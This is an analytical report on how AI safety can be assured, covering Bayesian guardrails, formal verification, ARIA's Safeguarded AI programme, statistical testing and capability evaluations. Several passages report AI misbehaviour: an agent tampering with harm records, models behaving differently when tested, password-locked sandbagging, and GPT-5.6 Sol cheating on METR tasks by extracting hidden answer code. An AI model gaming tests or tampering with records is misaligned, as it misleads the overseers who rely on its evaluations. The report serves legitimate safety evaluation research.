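Engineers know the equations of a power grid fairly well, but for many other tasks there are several rival theories of what an action would do, and no one knows which is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for a bound on the risk that holds despite this uncertainty. The method gives each theory in a list a prior weight. As observations come in, theories that predicted them well gain weight and the rest lose it. Before the AI system acts, a guardrail calculates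 the chance of harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

Averaging the theories' risk estimates by weight can lead a guardrail to allow a dangerous action. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing harm under theory A, which has 90% of the weight. The chance is 20% under theory B, which has 9% of the weight, and 90% under theory C, which has 1%. The weighted average is 3.6%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% allows the action. If B is true, the real risk is 20%, four times the limit.

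Bengio and colleagues instead use the worst prediction among the theories that are still plausible. They rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps A and B, which gives a bound of 20%, and blocks the action. With α = 0.005, it also keeps C, and the bound rises to 90%.

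They prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound, however long the system runs. If A, B and C started with equal weights, an α of 0.05 gives just under 85% confidence in the bound, and 0.005 gives just under 98.5%. Greater confidence requires the guardrail to account for less plausible theories.

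The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list and has some prior weight. It also assumes that a computer can work out the weights, which is rarely feasible for a rich set of theories. The paper has a simpler result for observations drawn independently from an unchanging source, where a single cautious theory eventually bounds the risk. That result doesn't give the amount of data needed, and Bengio and colleagues call the independence assumption unrealistic.

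An experiment tested the guardrails on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a payout was too large. The agent could pull up to 25 times and began with 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts. For 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With middling values of α, it performed much like the plain average, sometimes with more explosions.

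Even a guardrail that used the true theory let many machines explode when the limit on risk was 10% per action. A 10% risk of explosion on each of 25 actions results in a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A regulator would therefore need to limit the risk over the whole period of use as well as for each action.

The system may also learn the wrong theory of what harm is. As long as the records are accurate, "harm occurred" and "the records show harm" fit the data equally well, so no amount of accurate data favours the right theory. An agent could then satisfy the wrong theory by tampering with the records. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both theories until the records first become inaccurate, and could block that first act of tampering if the true theory counts it as harm.

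Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop this work further. LawZero aims to build a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own, and that could serve as a guardrail for other systems. Neural networks would have to approximate the calculations that the theorem treats as exact. Bengio and colleagues list this approximation among six open problems, and ask how to stop the agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

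### Modelling people and microbes

One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is an AI system that checks DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The system would have to show that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. For the world model, Dalrymple and colleagues list "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", which covers a large part of biology.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He argues that even with such rules, software could hardly get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares what some proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He notes that scientists still don't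 know what much of our RNA does.

The proponents' first answer is to put the uncertainty into the world model, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. This avoids overstating what is known, but it doesn't make the guarantee useful. If the model has to allow for everything biologists don't know about new sequences, the verifier will probably reject nearly all of them, as the cautious guardrail did with the slot machine.

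Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system powerful enough to endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to rule out every plan that could do harm. An arsonist, for example, can burn down a house without being able to predict how the fire will spread.

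The better reply from proponents of guaranteed safety is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down, so a regulator can challenge them. Some claims need far fewer assumptions than others. A proof that a DNA synthesiser never makes a sequence on a fixed list requires very few assumptions about biology, although it gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

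In the online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a collaborator of the physicist Max Tegmark replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This is a good answer to arguments from Rice's theorem, and it works for software, but it doesn't help with the human body or the economy, which nobody designed. Another participant, though enthusiastic about software that carries its own proof, found the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

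### Missing harms, physical machines and lost abilities

Even with a perfect world model, specifying "harm" would be as hard as specifying "never helps build a weapon". Engineers can use a measurable stand-in, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a capable system may find ways to satisfy it while still causing the harm. One could instead require that a system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but no one can reliably read a black-box model's beliefs.

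Some proponents of guaranteed safety suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system when its parts are too hard to specify. For example, no formula defines a correct label for every picture of a pedestrian, but a formula can require that a car never gets too close to a pedestrian. This works when the harm is physical and easy to locate. They also hope that AI systems will propose specifications and find cases where two of them disagree. This could expose omissions, but not those that all the proposed specifications share.

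They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do. This is a weaker defence than it seems, because a verifier checks only what the specification contains, whereas a tester can recognise an unexpected injury as a failure even if no one had listed it.

Hardware is another source of doubt. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware, and one known method is to read a row of memory so often that bits flip in the next row. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for hardware that extends proofs down to the physical level, with sensors that erase secret keys if they detect tampering. Each such layer would make some attacks harder, but the proofs would still depend on assumptions about physics and about whether the factory built the chip as designed.

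Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has fundamental limits. Part of the argument is that having a system check the meaning of its own output is NP-complete even in simplified forms, so it runs into the same difficulty as verifying neural networks. That is a reason not to promise a general-purpose checker, but it is no objection to designing systems that are easier to check.

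Requiring proof also limits what an AI system can do. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but thinks that offering such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the expense of this approach falls over time, because developers can reuse specifications and tools for each new system. That is plausible for power grids or code, where the task stays much the same. But a general assistant would mainly lose the ability to handle the many requests that nobody has specified, and reusing existing specifications wouldn't restore it.

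Tegmark would remove the commercial disadvantage by law. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he argues that building artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as selling a drug without them already is. As evidence that proof is feasible, he describes turning a small trained network into Python code and proving that the code adds any numbers correctly, which he calls a toy example. The comparison with drugs supports requiring quantitative bounds better than requiring proof, because companies estimate a drug's risks from trials on people.

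### What happened to ARIA's programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was the largest public test of the idea. Dalrymple was its first director, and its early 2024 thesis was titled "constructing guaranteed safety". ARIA wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. One part would build tools for writing models and proofs, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would test the results in industry.

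On 28 November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that ARIA had cancelled the main phase of the training work, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said he would more likely than not have chosen no team. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills without special training. According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for that phase went to the tools.

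ARIA later dropped the planned second round of projects in which software controls physical equipment. Those projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of providing powerful AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient.

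It has kept the tools, including languages for world models, specifications and certificates. The existing industrial projects will run to their planned end. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Cybersecurity comes first, and grid control remains a later application. Dalrymple's leading idea in November was a formally verified firewall for power and water systems, whose connections once ran over dedicated wires and now use the internet. A funding call in 2026 also offered money to teams that would attack verified components, which is sensible because researchers have found many faults just beyond what the proofs cover.

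A firewall's specification covers which messages may pass, so it can be proved without a model of human behaviour. ARIA's programme has largely moved from proving what an AI system will do to proving properties of the software it writes. ARIA dropped the larger demonstrations before running them, so they provide no evidence that gatekeepers work or that they fail. Its reasons for dropping them still matter to a regulator, because a gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get an equally dangerous model without one.

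*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found, in its section on formal verification, that current methods could not provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, though further work might lead to practical techniques. The July 2026 edition repeats that judgment almost word for word and adds that the methods are neither common nor practical for frontier systems. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, were on its steering committee.

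## Statistical testing: what a run of clean results can show

In statistical testing, testers run the system on a sample of inputs, count the failures and calculate how high the failure probability could plausibly be. They don't need a world model or any knowledge of how the system works inside. The estimate always has some chance of being wrong. It also assumes that the inputs represent real use, the tests are independent, the system doesn't change, someone can reliably recognise a failure, and nobody is choosing inputs to cause one.

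### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To have 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, testers need to run so many tests that a system at p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Solving for n gives

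n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Limit on failures per use | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure | Failures at the limit, with 100 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten thousand | 29,956 | 47,400 | 10,000 a day |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 100 a day |
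| One in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | One every ten days |

The same bound applies to failures per hour. Aviation has a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that a system meets it would take about three billion hours of running without such a failure, or over 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

One failure during the test doesn't refute the claim, but it raises the number of tests needed by 58%, to about 4.74/p. Testers should decide in advance how many failures to allow, because if they plan for none and extend the run only when one occurs, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

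The zero-failure test also rejects many systems that meet the standard. A system whose true failure probability is half the limit has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3/p tests. To have a good chance of passing, a system needs a true failure probability about a tenth of the limit, which would let it pass 74% of the time.

At 100 million uses a day, a model that fails once in a million uses would fail about 36,500 times a year. To show that it would fail less than once a year, testers would need about 110 billion clean tests, equivalent to three years of real use. At any volume, the bound requires about three times as many clean tests as the number of uses in which one failure would be acceptable.

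### Why testing cannot reach the highest standards

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and such systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

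Engineers can also predict reliability from how failures become rarer as they fix bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.08% as engineers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for the flight after engineers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

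Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing and fixing software has diminishing returns because the faults that cause failures most often show up first, leaving the rarer ones. In their data from a military-style command and control system, total test time grew about twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

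They also calculated that if a system has run for t hours without failure, someone with no earlier evidence about it should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. That person would therefore need to have watched it run for a billion hours without failure to give it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

One way around the problem is to design systems that don't need such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for British nuclear plants under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in ten thousand demands. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety mechanisms. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to show ultra-high reliability this way.

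Testing self-driving cars runs into the same limits at much less demanding failure rates. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many test miles it would take to compare their death rate with that of American drivers, then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Google's test cars drove themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

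Deaths in car crashes are rare, and a safer car causes even fewer, which makes its death rate harder to measure. Injuries and minor crashes are more common, so a few million clean miles could support a claim about how often they happen. But a low rate of minor crashes doesn't establish a low rate of deaths, which may have different causes.

Systems that testers can run much faster than people use them are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system gets one input a day in use, but a test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing could be enough even for their aircraft standard. Language models have some of this advantage, because a developer can run millions of requests on many computers at once. The developer can therefore run enough tests, at least in number, to support a claim of one failure in a million requests.

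In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test setup is realistic and whether the method for judging failures can be trusted. They also denied others' claims that they had set a universal limit of one failure in ten thousand or a hundred thousand demands. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect about it.

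### How earlier evidence can reduce the number of tests

Testers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it, such as the performance of similar systems or a proof about part of the design. Bayesian inference represents this evidence as a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify every detail of a prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, testers need to justify only one or two statements about the prior, and then assume the worst prior consistent with those statements.

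Suppose the limit is one failure in ten thousand uses, and earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that the system is at least ten times better. The worst case puts that 90% at exactly one in a hundred thousand and the other 10% just above the limit. After n clean tests, the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)^n]

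This reaches 95% after about 8,300 tests instead of 30,000. With only 50% initial confidence, it would take nearly 33,000 tests, so a prior that weak doesn't reduce the testing needed. Mistakes in the prior also affect the result. If the testers claimed 90% initial confidence when the evidence justified only 60%, their 8,300 clean tests support 76% confidence, not 95%.

Shorter tests need stronger priors to support the same conclusion. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure. To conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, someone would have had to believe almost the same thing before the test.

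A strong prior could rest on the record of similar systems, a development process that has worked before, or a series of small changes to a trusted design. But if a process has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is only (n + 1)/(n + 2). It takes eight successes to reach 90%, and each earlier system must have run long enough to show that it met the standard. The next system must also be similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

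This is a serious obstacle for frontier models, because developers build each generation to do things the last one couldn't. A prior about a small, fixed component is easier to justify. For example, a proof that a network filter follows its rules could justify high confidence that it will never break them, and the remaining doubts would mainly be about the proof's assumptions.

### A two-stage certificate

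*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to build statistical tests into regulation. A regulator sets δ, the highest acceptable failure probability, and ε, the range of input variation the system must handle, such as glare on a camera or different wording of a request. The developer then uses the RoMA and gRoMA tools to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. The system passes if this bound is no higher than δ, and must be tested again after any major change.

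RoMA makes many random variations of one input within ε and records the system's confidence in the strongest wrong answer for each. It then checks whether these scores follow a bell curve, transforming them mathematically if necessary. If they do, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often a variation would lead to a wrong answer. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The bell curve allows an estimate of the failure rate even when no failure has been seen, but for very rare failures the estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where there are no data to check it.

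Levy and Perl report that in earlier trials on small networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a trial with random typing errors in text, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94% in two cases, against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. That is good accuracy for failure rates of about 6%, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is over a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

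Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic emergency brake that has to recognise pedestrians, with a limit of one in a billion per hour. They describe how certification would work but report no measurements. gRoMA calculates its margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about ln(1/α)/(2t²) samples for a margin of t and a chance of error of α. If the limit were one in a billion per image, 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10^18 images, or 73 years at a billion images a second. The zero-failure bound would require 4.6 billion images. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative, and that some safe systems might fail certification for this reason.

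They also claim that the tools scale to "arbitrary architectures", but this does not hold for language models as a formal guarantee. When inputs contain typing errors, the models' scores often don't follow a bell curve, even after the transformation, so RoMA can't certify the models against such errors. Levy and Perl suggest changing ε to a kind of variation that gives a bell curve, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. The certificate would then cover variations chosen to suit the mathematics and leave out the typing errors that users make. RoMA also needs a score for the strongest wrong answer, which is easy to find when a system chooses from a list of labels but not when it writes a page of text.

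The scheme's division of work between regulator and developer is more useful than its tools. A public body must set the acceptable level of risk before anyone runs the test, so a developer can't choose the limit after seeing the results. A regulator could keep this rule and measure the risk with the zero-failure bound or another method.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so it may comply with a prompt it refused earlier. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, therefore get more information from each test by estimating the probability that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities can all be above zero even if the test finds no failures.

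The forecast concerns the most dangerous prompts. The researchers found that the highest probability of any one prompt working rises along a predictable curve as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 works once in 10^8 attempts and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10^6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the researchers assume it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then work about once in 32,000 attempts, and the worst in a million about once in 340. In practice, the researchers fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

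They tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

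In most of these experiments, failure meant producing one particular sentence of instructions, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. There, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one prompt would work on more than half of its attempts. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but a model's choice between two options may not reliably predict what it does with real tools.

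Jones and colleagues never forecast beyond a thousand times the size of the test, because they needed to check the forecasts. Popular models handle billions of requests, so a developer would have to extend the curve much further without knowing whether it still holds. A developer can still use the forecasts as a warning that a clean test is misleading, but they are too uncertain to certify that a model meets a precise limit.

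### Which assumptions hold for frontier models

Developers can make test inputs fairly representative of ordinary use by drawing them at random from records of real conversations. This works less well for the most serious harms. If one request in 100,000 concerns dangerous biology, a random sample of three million contains about 30 such requests. Thirty clean answers show only that the model fails on less than about 10% of requests of this kind. Testers can deliberately collect more of them, but the result then depends on how closely the collected requests match what people will ask.

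There are no records yet of how people will use a new ability or tool. Small differences in a request can also change a model's response. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and helping with 5% to 20% of harmful requests after minor changes in format or wording. Even with realistic inputs, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

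Tests are independent if testers sample them at random, but not if testers write 300 prompts and reword each one a hundred times. Those 30,000 tests may contain little more information than the original 300, in which case they would support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in a hundred, not one in ten thousand.

Developers who combine safeguards also need them to fail independently. If three filters each miss one dangerous answer in a thousand, and their misses are independent, all three miss only one in a billion. If they miss the same answers, all three still miss one in a thousand. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Filters trained on similar data could easily fail together too,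 so testers have to measure how often the whole combination fails.

A developer can keep a system unchanged by freezing a version along with its instructions, tools and filters, and can repeat three million automated tests after each update. An AI agent that works for days is harder to test because its notes and earlier actions alter what it does next. Its failure probability may rise over time, so a thousand clean one-hour runs are weak evidence about the fiftieth hour. Butler and Finelli point out that if the probability does change, testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage of the task.

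When there are many tests, a program, often another language model, usually has to judge which answers are failures. If it misses half of all failures, testers need twice as many clean results, or about 6/p. If it can't detect a certain kind of failure at all, no number of tests will find it. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in a thousand would also produce 3,000 false alarms for people to review in a test of three million. Reviewing them may be manageable when the failure is easy to recognise, such as revealing a password, but it is much harder when only a specialist could tell whether the instructions for a weapon would work.

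The assumption that nobody is trying to cause a failure does not hold for misuse. Levy and Perl exclude attackers from their certificate, and Jones and colleagues assume that people don't adapt their prompts to the model's responses. Even without adapting, an attacker can succeed by repeating a prompt, since one that works once in 340 attempts has a 95% chance of working at least once in a thousand. A regulator can therefore reasonably ask for a tested failure rate only for ordinary use of a frozen version.

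## Capability tests, human trials and adversarial testing

Assessing the risk of misuse requires a different kind of test, the capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do. Testers give the model a dangerous task, or a safe imitation of one, and try to get the best performance they can from it. One success proves that the model has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task or the testers may have worded it badly, withheld a tool or stopped too early.

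### Britain's hacking tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. An attack on one range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the range's ordinary IT systems.

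The warning was justified. About a month later, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. The counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

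| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one run that a technical fault cut short |
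| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the true gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones may be smaller than the gap in the table. Twelve successes in twelve are much more informative, supporting 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time under these conditions.

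AISI described the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That fairly describes the models' ability on this network, since better software around the models, a bigger budget or human help could improve the results. But it doesn't mean that real companies are at least this vulnerable. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and no security team was there to respond, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access than AISI intended.

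### When "not found" is evidence of inability

Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a model can't do something. If it succeeds on 5% of attempts, it has a 60% chance of failing all ten. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. In AISI's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), a run cost about $10 on average, so those 50 attempts might cost $500.

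Testers call the work of getting a model's best performance "elicitation". AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, in experiments with Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking abilities, recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens or steps than evaluators typically allowed. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

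Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, another 25-fold increase would take the model to 55%. AISI cautions that this pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity.

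Time limits can hide an ability completely. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded twelve failures.

A regulator therefore needs to compare the testers' effort with what an attacker could spend. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If skilled testers spend $50,000 on a task without succeeding, that is some evidence that a criminal with $500 wouldn't succeed either, but much weaker evidence that a hostile government would fail.

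The tools in a test should also match those an attacker would have, but realistic tools can make the test dangerous. AISI used to give models internet access in some tests because attackers would have it. It tightened its controls on that access after an incident in which AI agents acted against real people, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Zero Energy ran with the internet off, which was a sensible precaution, but a failure offline is weaker evidence about what an attacker could do online.

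Testers also have to consider fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Anyone who can download a model can train it to stop refusing requests or teach it things it didn't know. The latest Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers deliberately retrain openly released models for harmful purposes to see what they could do.

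Fine-tuning can also reveal a model's hidden abilities. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore full performance without the password. However, testers need to know what good performance looks like, which is difficult if the task is beyond human experts.

Even after a thorough search, a claim of inability needs a safety margin. Testers can establish one by showing that the model also fails at much easier tasks than the dangerous ones, as long as they have ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates on real software and hardware for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, and Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%.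 Neither solved any Elite challenges, the top category. But both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for models. That makes it hard to say how far either model is from solving an Elite challenge.

Margins also shrink over time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold margin would last about 27 months. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, so the same margin would last under 16 months. The next two models AISI reported on were well ahead of that trend.

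Outsiders can judge a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if they know how testers looked for it. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that developers who report no dangerous biological ability "above threshold" should disclose the test procedure, the threshold and the reasons for choosing it. Where publishing these details would be dangerous, they propose that independent auditors review them privately. If that is also impossible, they argue, the result shouldn't count as support for releasing the model. A regulator could adopt the same rule.

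### A laboratory trial with novices

A model can do well on written biology questions without being much help in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests and answers, were off.

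For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters, making no difference or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues also combined the results for all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which again includes both no effect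 and a doubling.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at such low success rates. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of those with it to complete the core tasks. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

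Some results suggested that AI helped. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the people with AI reached the step. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, though that difference could be due to chance. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

A regulator may conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not make this work easy for novices, because 73 of the 77 people who had them still failed. A very large effect on novices is also unlikely. The trial does not show that the models gave no help, and its result can't be extended to trained biologists or to people with more practice in using AI. The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but harder because they could only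 work during set hours for eight weeks.

The result also provides very little evidence about current models. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the trial ended, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A similar trial of each new model would probably finish too late to inform a decision about its release. A regulator could still use trials to check how well faster written tests predict what people can do in a laboratory.

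### A measurement that depends on how testers treat cheating

METR, a research nonprofit, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR judged that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or of copying itself and operating outside human control. The estimate left a margin because such projects would take people far longer than a few hours.

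By June 2026, this kind of argument had become much harder to make. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the tasks prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

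| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

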